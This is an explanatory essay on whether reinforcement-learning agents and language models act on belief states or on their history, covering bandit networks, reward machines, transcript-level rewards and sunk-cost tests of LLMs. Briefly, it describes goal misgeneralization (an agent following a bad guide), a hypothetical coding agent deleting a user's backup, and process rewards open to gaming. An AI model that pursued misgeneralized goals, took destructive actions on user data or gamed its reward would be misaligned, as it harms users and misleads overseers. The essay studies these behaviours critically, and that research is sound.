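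Mikulik and colleagues then compared how the networks and the ideal player work internally. An ideal bandit player needs to store only the number of wins and losses on each arm, whereas the bandit networks had memories of 512 numbers. The researchers trained a second network to translate these memories into the ideal player's counts. If the two systems perform the same computation, translating a memory and then updating it should give the same result as updating it and then translating it, and the translated memory should lead to the same choices. When both conditions hold, one system can simulate the other.

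The ideal player could simulate the trained networks very well, but they did not always simulate it accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks' memories contain more than the counts. An ideal predictor ends up in the same internal state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may store the two sequences differently because nothing in its training rewards it for forgetting the order.

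A network's memory can record the order of past observations without that order affecting its choices. When Mikulik and colleagues translated counts into a network's memory, they had to fill in most of the 512 numbers with averages, so the resulting memory may be one that never occurs in normal play. The network's poorer output with this memory is therefore only weak evidence that order affects its normal behaviour.

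Kuo and colleagues repeated the comparison on six kinds of task. In one, the Tiger task, an agent chooses between a door hiding treasure (a reward of +10) and a door hiding a tiger (−100), and can listen for a noisy clue (−1) before choosing. Even where standard networks earned close to the maximum reward, their recurrent memories held more than the belief state. Kuo and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next observation and reward, passing the memory through a narrow layer. That layer came much closer to the ideal beliefs than the standard networks' memories did.

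The predictive networks also adapted better. Both kinds of network trained on a Tiger task with a moving tiger and clues that were right 70% of the time, then faced clues that were right 80% of the time. The predictive networks averaged about −16 and the standard ones about −26. Keeping unneeded details of the past in memory may make it harder to adapt to a new task, even if those details did no harm in the old one. But the extra training could also have helped the predictive networks in other ways.

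### Reading beliefs from inside a network

Researchers can also study an agent's memory by training a simple decoder to recover the belief state from it. The decoder can be linear because, as *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) explains, the probability of any event within a fixed number of steps is a weighted sum of the entries in the belief state.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks only to predict future reward in simulated mouse experiments where a drink usually followed an odour. In one version, the drink failed to arrive on 10% of trials, so during the wait it was uncertain whether the drink would come. A linear decoder applied to the trained networks' activity explained 67% of the variation in the ideal beliefs, compared with 41% for untrained networks. In the version where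 the drink always came, the figures were 61% and 38%.

Decoding is weak evidence on its own, as the scores for untrained networks show. A large random network responds differently to almost every sequence of inputs, so a decoder can extract beliefs from it as it could from a complete log of those inputs. A network also doesn't need to hold the full belief state to do well. Hennig and colleagues found that networks with only two units could predict reward accurately, although the ideal belief state in the task had 25 entries.

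How long a trace of the past lasts is more informative. After an odour with no drink, the networks trained with missing drinks returned to their resting activity soon after the last moment a drink could arrive. The networks that had always received a drink took longer in every case. In the first group, the trace of the odour therefore faded at about the time it stopped being useful for prediction. Similarly, Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found that as training went on, the networks' memories shared more information with beliefs that mattered for control and less with other beliefs.

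Most language models are transformers, which can look back over all the preceding text without having to compress it into a single memory. Their record of the past therefore always contains more than a belief state, and it is harder to tell which parts of it affect their output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested language models, including Qwen3.5-9B, on sequences produced by processes with hidden states. A linear decoder could recover the ideal beliefs from the models' internal activity, but the models' predictions matched those of a simpler description of the sequence, so they did not fully use the information the models had about the hidden state.

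Researchers can test whether a network uses a belief by changing that belief. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a small part of a transformer's activity represented its beliefs about each of several interacting agents. The researchers replaced that part with the corresponding activity from a different sequence. The altered transformer then predicted the next item of that sequence almost as well as an unaltered transformer predicts the next item of the sequence it is given. This is much better evidence that the beliefs drive the predictions than finding the beliefs in the activity, but it does not rule out that the rest of the history also influences the predictions.

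### Swapping the order of the evidence

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, ran the permutation test on transformers that learned from reward. The agent had to identify a hidden target. The agent could pay to consult tools of known reliability, and it received the full reward, minus its costs, only if its final answer was right. Wu and colleagues changed the order of the tools' results while keeping the ideal beliefs, remaining budget and remaining number of calls the same.

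On average, the swap moved 1.4% of the agent's probability from some actions to others. By comparison, raising the number of remaining calls from two to four moved 18.7%, in cases chosen because the extra calls should matter. So these agents had learned to treat different orders almost alike, even though their record showed the full order. The swap could still have had larger effects in a few cases.

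Wu and colleagues also trained agents on a reward for immediate progress after each tool call. These agents' memories tracked the ideal beliefs about as well as those of the agents trained on final outcomes, and the order of the evidence had a similarly small effect (1.6%). But in 1,024 cases where the best action for the long term differed from the best one for immediate progress, the agents trained on final outcomes chose the long-term action 89% of the time, compared with 11% for those trained on immediate progress.

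An agent can therefore play suboptimally without giving its past any special weight. The training objective can also change how the agent responds to risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes ways to train agents with memory to be sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge, which Bayes-optimal agents are not.

A second study found that the order of past pulls affected transformers' action probabilities. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers trained on bandit records labelled with the best arm. In theory, such a transformer should pull each arm with the probability that it is the best, a strategy known as Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues sorted the pulls in each record from lowest payoff to highest, which leaves the ideal beliefs unchanged. With 5,000 bandits in each test and records of 25 to 500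 pulls, sorting changed the transformers' average action probabilities in every test, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁷.

These tiny p-values show that the shift is real, but they don't measure its size. A long record sorted by payoff is extremely unlikely to occur in training, so a network can handle it badly while barely lowering its training score. Wu and colleagues measured the size of the effect on short records, and their result is compatible with this one.

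Chen and colleagues then rebuilt the transformer so that order could not affect it. Sorting now made no difference, but the new version failed another test because its action probabilities shifted when they replaced each arm's payoffs with the arm's average payoff plus a little noise that left the total unchanged. The variability of the payoffs is fixed in these bandits, so the agent has nothing to learn from their spread. A preference about order cannot explain this failure. The transformers seem to have learned a rule that approximates the ideal one but uses details it should ignore. One variant failed the same tests yet earned about as much as Thompson sampling, so better-calibrated beliefs would have added little to its reward.

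### Departures that might look like a preference

If a departure from belief tracking fades with more training on the same tasks, the agent probably had not finished learning. If it fades only after training on new kinds of situations, the agent probably had a wrong prior (starting assumptions that did not fit the test). A history-dependent goal becomes more plausible if the departure persists after both changes and the agent gives up reward to keep behaving that way.

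Kuo and colleagues found a clear case of incomplete learning in a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm paid 5. The standard network learned to pull the eleventh arm first, but it made too little use of its history and did not consistently act on what that pull revealed. A network with the same layers and an added prediction task learned the best policy.

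Perseveration, the habit of repeating earlier choices, is harder to explain. Tuzsus and colleagues tested 30 recurrent networks and 31 men on a four-armed bandit whose payoffs drifted over time. Both groups lost about as much by choosing inferior arms, but the networks switched arms on only 14.5% of trials, compared with 31.5% for the men. To separate habit from belief, Tuzsus and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of choosing arm i is proportional to:

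exp( β [ μ_i + φσ_i + ρH_i ] )

Here μ_i is the ideal estimate of the arm's payoff, σ_i is the uncertainty of that estimate, and H_i measures how often and how recently the agent chose the arm. The habit bonus, ρ, had a median of 16.6 payoff points for the networks and 9.66 for the men. The uncertainty bonus, φ, was positive for the men and slightly negative for the networks, so only the men sought out arms they knew little about.

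The gap in habit is smaller than it looks because the networks also responded less to differences in payoff, with a median β of 0.113 compared with 0.175 for the men. Together, the medians imply that a full-strength habit multiplies the odds of choosing an arm by about 6.5 for the networks and 5.4 for the men.

Taken literally, ρ describes a policy that depends on past choices even when beliefs are fixed. But the model assumes that the agent updates its estimates ideally. If a network is slow to lower its estimate of its preferred arm after that arm gets worse, the model will attribute some of the delay to habit. Training had stopped improving the networks, but it could have settled on a policy that was good without being optimal, and nothing in the reward favoured repetition. Incomplete learning is therefore a better explanation than a preference for repeating choices, although the experiment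 does not establish which is correct.

A permutation test with stable arms could help to settle whether an agent's memory does more than track beliefs. Suppose two records both show two wins and two losses on the left arm, and three wins and one loss on the right arm. The last pull is on the left arm in the first record and on the right arm in the second. If the agent chooses the left arm more often after the first record, it is repeating its last choice and losing an amount of expected reward that a researcher can calculate.

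In the most striking departure from belief tracking, an agent keeps following a bad guide. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit a set of targets in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order sometimes led the way and might disappear partway through. The agent's reward depended only on its own visits. It learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone. When researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the targets in the worst possible order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own rewards and so had evidence that something was wrong.

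*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that the agent even retraced an incorrect path after the guide had left. This was unsurprising, because it had met only near-perfect guides in training. A wrong prior could produce this behaviour. If an agent starts out thinking that one guide in a million is bad, and each failed visit is ten times likelier with a bad guide than with a good one, the odds become even only after six failures. An agent that had ruled out bad guides altogether would keep trusting the guide, however many visits failed.

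*Goal Misgeneralization* treats the behaviour as a sign that the agent had learned the wrong goal. But even a goal of staying close to the partner would be state-based, because it concerns where the partner is now. Retracing the path afterwards requires memory, but an agent that still believed the path was right would retrace it too.

The agent's developers suggest training it with a variety of guides, including unreliable ones. If it then learns to abandon a bad guide, its earlier failure to do so was probably due to a wrong prior. To test for a preference about the past, researchers could take two copies of the retrained agent and have only one follow a bad guide. They would then give both copies enough evidence to work out the correct order, and start them from the same place with no guide present. If the copy that had followed the bad guide kept returning to that guide's path and losing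 reward, a history-dependent goal would be a serious possibility.

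## What do agents learn when the reward depends on the past?

A belief state is all the memory an agent needs, but only if its reward doesn't depend on the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a task where the reward does. An agent moves around a grid looking for gold and platinum to sell at a market. It earns a reward only if it first finds equipment, then ore, and then reaches the market. Two agents can therefore enter the market from the same square and receive different rewards, depending on what they did earlier. Researchers call this kind of reward non-Markovian.

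### A reward machine for delivering mail

The standard tool for writing such rewards comes from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*. A reward machine has a few states of its own, separate from the states of the world. A labelling function L turns each step of the agent into a set of events, such as "reached the office". The machine then moves from its state u to a new state u′ and pays a reward r:

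u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′))
r = δ_r(u, L(s, a, s′))

Toro Icarte and colleagues use an office building laid out as a grid, where the agent collects coffee or mail and breaks any decoration it steps on. This machine rewards it for delivering the mail:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no mail yet) | Reaches the office | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | Reaches the mail room | u₁ | 0 |
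| u₀ | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| u₁ (mail collected) | Reaches the mail room | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| u₁ | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Every other step leaves the machine where it is and pays nothing.

Stepping into the office gives a reward of 1 after some histories and 0 after others, so the agent's square and action alone don't determine the reward. If the state is instead the pair (square, machine state), the same step always gives 1 from u₁ and 0 from u₀. The next pair also depends only on the present pair and the action. Adding the machine's state to what the agent observes therefore turns the task into an ordinary MDP.

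An agent without that input needs a memory. Suppose the building is a corridor of three squares, with the mail on the left, the office on the right and the agent in the middle. An agent that sees the machine's state goes left, comes back and goes right, which takes three moves. An agent that sees only its square and always makes the same choice in the middle will never deliver anything. It does better by choosing at random. If it goes left with probability p, it needs this many moves on average:

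2/p + 2/(1 − p) − 1

The best it can do is p = 1/2, which takes seven moves.

Adding what the agent is carrying to the state would also solve the problem, as adding castling rights does in chess. A patrol is a purer example of a reward that depends on the past, because an agent that must visit rooms A, B, C and D in order carries nothing that shows which rooms it has already visited.

### What a Markov reward cannot express

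Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a Markov reward, however well chosen, cannot always produce the same behaviour as one that depends on the past. For each of three kinds of task (a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories), they found examples that no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any of the four directions but must stick to it.

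Here is a version of their smallest interesting counterexample. An agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and moves to the other room whichever button it presses. The designer wants it to press a different button in each room and doesn't mind which goes with which. Let x_red and x_blue be the total discounted reward for always pressing that button in the first room, and y_red and y_blue the same for the second. The four policies are worth:

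- red, then blue: x_red + y_blue
- blue, then red: x_blue + y_red
- red in both: x_red + y_red
- blue in both: x_blue + y_blue

The first two values have the same sum as the last two, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies worth more than both of the others.

A reward of 1 for pressing a different button from last time solves the problem, and the machine has to remember only one press. The agent may not need to remember anything, because "red in the first room, blue in the second" is a Markov policy, one that depends only on the current room, and it earns the maximum reward. So a history-dependent reward does not guarantee a history-dependent policy. To find out which policy the agent has learned, an experimenter could force it to press blue in the first room. An agent with the fixed rule will press blue again in the second room, while an agent that tracks its last press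 will press red.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem as if every finite environment contained such a task. That is too strong, because in an environment with one state a designer can give the acceptable actions a higher reward than the others.

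Abel and Ho also review a later result by Bowling and colleagues, from 2023, on exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. The preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a first step, and let f and g be two futures that could follow it. In terms of utilities, the fifth axiom requires:

U(t, f) − U(t, g) = γ(t) · [U(f) − U(g)]

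The first step may shrink the difference between the two futures, but as long as γ(t) is positive it can't reverse their order. A traveller who wants to go home by a new route violates this axiom, because her first journey changes which way home she prefers.

History can also matter when one agent serves several people. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concerns an agent that combines goals with different discount factors. Suppose the agent adds up the wishes of a patient person (discount factor 0.9 per step) and an impatient one (0.5), giving them equal weight at the start. To follow its original plan after three steps, it must give the impatient person's remaining wishes only (0.5/0.9)³, or about 17%, of their initial weight relative to the patient person's. If it reset the weights to equal, it would abandon that plan.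 It can avoid this by keeping one extra number for each goal, which again enlarges the state.

A finite reward machine can count visits to a place up to ten, but Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it can't keep an unlimited count. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), reward machines are less expressive than linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually", because they can't specify properties of infinite sequences. But Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways to specify objectives in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and found that reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express tasks the other can't. The findings differ because Subramani and colleagues compared how the methods rank policies, and a reward machine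 can give graded rewards, while a logical formula is only true or false.

### Agents that learned the history

Hyde and Santos trained agents on four tasks in the office grid in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024). One agent received its position and the state of a reward machine that the researchers had inferred from earlier runs. Three recurrent networks received only the position but had memory, and a fifth agent had neither memory nor the reward machine's state. Because rewards were rare, the researchers made every tenth training run a perfect demonstration.

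The agent that saw the machine's state learned at least as fast as the others on every task. On the patrol, the simplest recurrent network did as badly as the agent without memory, while the other two recurrent networks, which can learn what to forget, made slow progress. On the coffee task, the agent without memory did as well as the rest. The shortest path to the office happened to run through the coffee square, so the agent could complete both stages without keeping track of them.

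The fastest learner read the machine's state from its input and did not remember the past either. If someone set that input to "A and B visited" at the start of a patrol, a well-trained agent of this kind would head for C. Its policy is Markov over the enlarged state, and the machine keeps the record of the past outside the agent.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) measured success rates, whereas Hyde and Santos reported rewards. In one task, agents saw ten symbols and then had to repeat them in reverse, so whether a symbol was correct depended on what the agent had seen earlier. In another, agents had to find an invisible path across a grid, and any wrong step sent them back to the start. The table shows average success over ten training runs for an agent without memory, two standard recurrent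 networks (GRU and LSTM) and a newer design, GatedDeltaNet.

| Memory | Recall in reverse | Invisible path | Invisible path with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| GRU | 90% | 14% | 18% |
| LSTM | 91% | 14% | 17% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 33% | 17% | 63% |

The recall results are clear evidence that training can teach an agent to act on its history. But having a memory was not enough, since two other designs with memory scored 1% or less. In the path task, by contrast, the basic reward depends only on reaching the goal, and memory helps the agent keep track of the path's hidden location.

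The novelty bonus, however, does depend on the past. The version in the table, known as E3B, pays the agent for observations unlike those it has already had in the same episode. If the agent's features simply identify its square, the formula reduces to:

bonus = 1/(λ + n)

Here n is the number of earlier visits to the square in this episode and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, the first visit earns 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. An agent that maximised this bonus would choose between the same two squares based on how often it had visited each in that episode, even if it knew everything about both. Malegaonkar and colleagues measured task success but did not test whether agents kept avoiding familiar squares once the bonus stopped.

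Their experiments also show that trained agents can fall far short of the best policy for a reward. When they added a tiny penalty for each step off the path, the best possible policy stayed the same, but every agent's success rate fell to zero. The agents had learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe. Adding either of the study's two novelty bonuses got the agents with suitable memories moving again.

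### Scoring a whole transcript

Language models that use tools produce a transcript of actions and results. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual training set-up, in which the agent produces a trajectory τ of observations and its own outputs and receives a single reward R(τ) at the end. The algorithm assigns this reward to the last token (a word or piece of a word) and zero to every earlier one.

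The reward R(τ) can be any function of the transcript τ. Suppose two coding agents produce identical files, but one of them deleted the user's backup and then restored it. A grader who reads the transcripts can give that agent a lower score, so the reward can depend on how the agent produced the files. An automatic test that checks only the files will give both agents the same score. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) uses a narrower form for the outcome reward, r(s_T), which depends only on the final state. This is equivalent to R(τ) if the "final state" includes the whole transcript, but not if it includes only the files.

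Many outcome rewards are of the narrower kind. As *VeriGate* (2026) explains, training on problems with checkable answers typically rewards only a correct final answer. Such a reward is hard to cheat if the checker is reliable, but it doesn't identify which steps helped. A process reward instead scores each step, but the scores usually come from another trained model, which may be biased or open to gaming.

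It may seem that scoring steps must teach an agent to care about its route. It needn't. Let Φ(s) be any measure of progress, equal to zero at every possible ending, and pay the agent for each change in it. The payments add up to:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = −Φ(s₀)

Every route from the same start receives the same total of these step rewards, so they don't change the ranking of routes. Other step rewards can change it. Wu and colleagues proved that maximising step rewards guarantees the best actions for the outcome only if every action with the highest total of step rewards, including all those still to come, is also best for the outcome. A score based only on the latest tool result can fail this condition because it ignores earlier evidence.

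Recent experiments show that rewarding an agent only for whole trajectories can raise its trajectory reward while lowering its average reward for individual steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tracked both during training. On the coding benchmark DeepCoder-MT, the trajectory reward rose by 0.331 while the average step reward fell by 0.097. The model may have learned to make rough attempts and repair them after feedback. If so, its actions would depend more on history, but only because earlier attempts are informative.

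Adding scores for individual steps to the trajectory reward can help. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this, giving the step scores less weight where later chance events made them unreliable. Three language models improved on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. A model can also learn to find faulty steps without being rewarded for it. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model checked solutions step by step but was rewarded only for judging the final answer correctly. It scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding faulty steps. An error in a step is evidence that the answer is wrong, so checking the steps can help a model judge the answer.

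None of these comparisons put a model in the same situation after different pasts, so they don't show whether the model prefers a particular route to the result or takes it only because it works. The patrol and recall experiments show that training can produce history-dependent behavior when designers make the reward depend on history, but they are not evidence that it arises when the reward depends only on the result. Language models might also pick up such behavior before any reinforcement learning, from text by people who often care how things came about.

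## Do language models honour sunk costs in written scenarios?

People often finish a bad meal because they have paid for it, or repair an old car again because the last repair was expensive. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost effect. People become more willing to continue something after putting in money, time or effort they cannot recover, even though this does not make continuing more worthwhile. Language models learn from text that contains many examples of this habit and many warnings against it, so training could push a model either way.

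Suppose that finishing a project costs a further c, succeeds with probability p and then brings in v. An agent that cares only about the money to come continues if:

pv > c

The amount already spent does not appear. An agent honours sunk costs if its choice changes with that amount while p, v and c stay the same. (The endowment effect, an attachment to things a person still owns, is a separate matter.)

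### Two ways of testing people

In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer arranged for a university theatre to give randomly chosen buyers of season tickets a discount. Buyers who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although everyone held the same ticket and the price they paid carried no information about the plays. This was a matched-state test, except that the buyers who got a discount had a few more dollars left.

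Arkes and Blumer also used written problems. In one, an airline president has put $10 million into developing a plane that radar cannot detect. When the work is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Most people said they would spend the rest of the research funds to finish. A comparison group read a version in which an employee merely suggested spending the last of the research funds on such a plane, and most of them refused. This comparison is less clean, because the first group could complete a nearly finished plane, while the second did not know how much of a plane the money would buy.

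Barry Staw, who studied decisions in organisations, used a different design in 1976. Participants divided research money between two divisions of a company, one of which had received money five years earlier. Staw varied whether participants had chosen that division themselves and whether it had done well since. They gave the previously funded division the most when they had chosen it and it had done badly, a pattern researchers call escalation of commitment. The earlier sum was the same for everyone, so the experiment tested the effect of being responsible for a decision, not of having spent more. Arkes and Blumer found no consistent difference between people's own decisions and other people's, so the two designs may measure different things.

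### When earlier spending is useful information

If a company funds 80% of the good projects it considers and 20% of the bad ones, and half of all proposals are good, then a funded project has an 80% chance of being good. Someone who knows only that the company has spent $9 million on a project is therefore right to be more hopeful about it. The spending may also have produced a half-built plane, which lowers the cost of finishing. And quitting may harm a manager's reputation, which is a future consequence of the decision.

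A fair scenario therefore has to state the prospects and the remaining cost, and keep them the same in both versions. Both could give the cost of finishing as $1 million and the expected revenue as $600,000, with only one adding that $9 million has already been spent. Even then, people may not believe the figures. Arkes and Blumer found that people who had already invested in the plane gave it a better chance of success, which is a mistaken belief about the present state.

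### One model as investor, adviser and colleague

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted Staw's problem for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in four studies with 6,500 trials.

In the first study, the model played a finance executive dividing $20 million between two divisions, one of which had been given $10 million five years earlier by either the model or a predecessor. When that division had since done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if the earlier choice was its own and $5.18 million if it was the predecessor's. When the division had done well, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. The model gave less to the division when it had done badly, and slightly less still when the earlier choice was its own, which is the opposite of what Staw found in people.

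However, the groups differed in more than responsibility. A model that had made the first choice was also told that senior managers were watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. The newly hired executive faced no such threat, so the two groups' present situations differed too. In addition, the model had picked the division in one group, while in the other it was picked at random. Any of these differences might explain the $0.53 million gap.

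In the second study the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone and now proposed either putting more money into the same division or moving it to the other one. The model supported 28 of the 1,000 proposals to reinvest, all of them after good results. Barkett and colleagues report that it supported escalation in 26% of all cases, but that figure also counts its support for moving the money. Oddly, the model supported moving money out of a recovering division in 85.8% of cases, but out of one that was still declining in only 12.6%. Its low support for reinvestment is therefore weak evidence that it reasoned carefully about costs and benefits.

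In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly. When one copy made the decision and the other advised, 46.2% of the discussions ended in escalation, compared with 99.2% when the two decided as peers. How the group was organised had a striking effect, but every pair had the same past, so the study can't show that the past investment caused the escalation. Two peers might talk each other into backing one division even if neither division had received any money before. The published averages also conflict. If the two kinds of group gave the consumer division 46.2% and 99.2% of the money, as reported, the overall average should be about 73%, but it is given as 48.7%.

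In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years and whose stock options depended on it. The executive was also going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. The study again had no comparison condition without the long commitment. The stock options alone would give even an executive who ignored the past a selfish reason to support the division. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the past commitment by keeping the options, the divorce and the fees, but telling half of the copies of the model that they had joined the company last week.

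None of the four studies included a version without an earlier investment. The first comes closest to testing whether history matters, and it found no escalation. The high figures in two of the others come from changes to the present situation or from comparisons that don't vary the past.

### The problem of famous experiments

The training text of any language model probably includes the classic sunk-cost problems, along with their results and the lesson psychologists draw from them. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, designed tests around this difficulty. The prompts either named the experiment or presented the same task as routine work, and they used either the textbook scenario or an invented one with the same structure. Bose also varied the model's persona, adding a sentence that described it as agreeable, one that described it as sceptical and independent, or no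 description, which made twelve conditions in all.

A test of conformity shows why the design is useful. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people judge which of three lines matches another after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it and gave the model no persona, the model conformed in 83.3% of the textbook trials, sometimes stating the right answer before overriding it. A researcher who ran only the named version might have concluded that the model gives in to social pressure.

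When given the agreeable persona and the name of the experiment, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of invented ones. It may have been reproducing a memorised result.

Bose tested whether a sentence about earlier investment made gpt-oss-120B more likely to continue a project. With or without that sentence, the scenario made clear that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. The model continued equally often in both versions in nine of the twelve conditions. In the other three, the rates differed by at most 1.9 percentage points, or about three answers in 160, and in two of those the model continued less often when the investment was mentioned. Bose puts the usual effect in humans at about 35 points.

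Memorisation could also produce this null result, since "ignore sunk costs" is one of the best-known lessons in economics. But the model ignored sunk costs in invented projects too, so it was not just recalling the answer to a particular problem. If it had learned the general lesson and applied it to new cases, its choices there were still independent of the earlier spending. It is unclear whether it would apply the lesson when the task looks less like a textbook exercise.

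When a prompt explains that quitting is the better option, a model may quit every time, regardless of the history, so its choices would not reveal a small tendency to continue. Bose also tested only one model on sunk costs, using one textbook scenario and one invented scenario.

### What a unanimous refusal can hide

Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, makes such a pull visible because it returns a probability for each option instead of written text. Its choice is simply the option with the highest probability:

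choice = argmaxᵢ pᵢ

With two options, a change from 1% to 49% leaves the choice exactly as it was.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave Jev one of Arkes and Blumer's problems and an edited version, with and without earlier spending. They also reversed the order of the answers. All 2,000 responses rejected the investment. The mean probability of investing nevertheless rose in every comparison:

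| Version | Answer listed first | Without earlier spending | With earlier spending | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.00% | 7.12% | 6.12 |
| Original | Yes | 1.00% | 5.92% | 4.92 |
| Edited | No | 0.00% | 9.16% | 9.16 |
| Edited | Yes | 0.00% | 9.39% | 9.39 |

The confidence intervals extend at most about a quarter of a point either side, so these rises are not noise. However, the intervals reflect only how the model varies on these prompts, and do not show how it would respond to sunk-cost problems in general.

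In the original problem, earlier spending raised the probability of investing by five points, which multiplied the odds by about six to eight. If the odds rose by the same factor in a closer decision, where the probability started at 20%, it would reach between 61% and 65% and Jev would choose to invest. Nobody knows whether the effect would carry over. The calculation only shows that a unanimous refusal in an easy case is poor evidence about closer ones.

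Software may also act on the probabilities directly. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. If the probability falls from 83% to 77%, the request goes to a person, even though the model's preferred answer stays the same. On these averages, a company that sent every project with a probability above 5% to an investment committee would send only the projects it had already spent money on.

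It is less clear that the shift reflects a preference about the past. TypeSafe trains Jev's probabilities to match how often answers are right, so 7% may mean that the model gives refusing a slightly lower chance of being correct. That could even be reasonable if the problem leaves the project's stage or prospects partly open, as the plane problem does. The prompt with earlier spending is also worded differently, and a placebo history about another company's spending would help show whether the wording alone causes the shift.

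The same study gives another reason to distrust results from well-known problems. Jev had to judge whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely than the first. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the well-known version and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version. Its sunk-cost choices stayed the same when that problem was edited, but the shift in probability was larger in the edited version.

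### Why the results differ

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 200 management scenarios. In its test for escalation of commitment, the model reads about a past decision and evidence against it, then rates how strongly it intends to change course. The decision is the model's own in one version and someone else's in the other.

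If a₁ is the intention to change the model's own decision and a₂ the intention to change the other person's, the size of the bias is:

(a₂ − a₁) / max(a₁, a₂)

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored an average of 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. A model would get that score if it rated its intention at 50% for someone else's decision and 44% for its own. This is a small effect in the same direction as in humans. The amount spent does not vary, so the effect concerns responsibility, as in Staw's experiment. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats the same dataset as a source of sunk-cost tests. It reports only an average shift across many kinds of judgement, so we can't tell from its figures whether any model honours sunk costs.

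Another test in the battery comes closer to a matched-state test. It adapts a problem about a theatregoer who has lost either a ticket or the same amount in cash. Either way she has no ticket and has lost the same amount, but people are less willing to buy a ticket after losing a ticket than after losing cash. Malberg and colleagues replaced the ticket with a business investment, and GPT-4o scored 0.74, a large difference between two losses of the same size. But a failed investment, unlike a lost ticket, may be a sign that the next one will fail too, so the model may have been treating the past loss as evidence about the new investment.

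The main results look less contradictory once the designs are side by side:

| Test | What differed in the past | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkett and colleagues, first study | Who chose the division | Threat to the model's job; how the division was chosen | $0.53 million less for its own failed choice |
| Barkett and colleagues, fourth study | Nothing | No comparison group | 68.95% to the failing division |
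| Bose | Whether the firm had already invested | The sentence mentioning it | Almost no change in choices |
| Imperatrice and colleagues | Whether the firm had already invested | Wording, and possibly the project's stage | No change in choices; probability up by 5 to 9 points |
| Malberg and colleagues, escalation | Who made the decision | The wording that says so | 0.12 for GPT-4o |

The models' choices barely changed when researchers varied the earlier spending. The dramatic figure comes from a scenario that gave the model present reasons to back the failing division. Jev's shift in probabilities is compatible with Bose's null result, which came from counting choices in a problem with an obvious answer. The effect may also differ between models. Bose cites a 2026 battery of tests by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in all eight models tested. Imperatrice and colleagues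 cite 2026 experiments on mental accounting in which the strength and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

A better test would hold the remaining cost at $1 million and raise the promised return until the model was equally likely to continue or quit. If the model reached that point at a return of $1 million when the firm had spent nothing, but at $800,000 when the firm had already spent $9 million, the sunk-cost effect would be $200,000.

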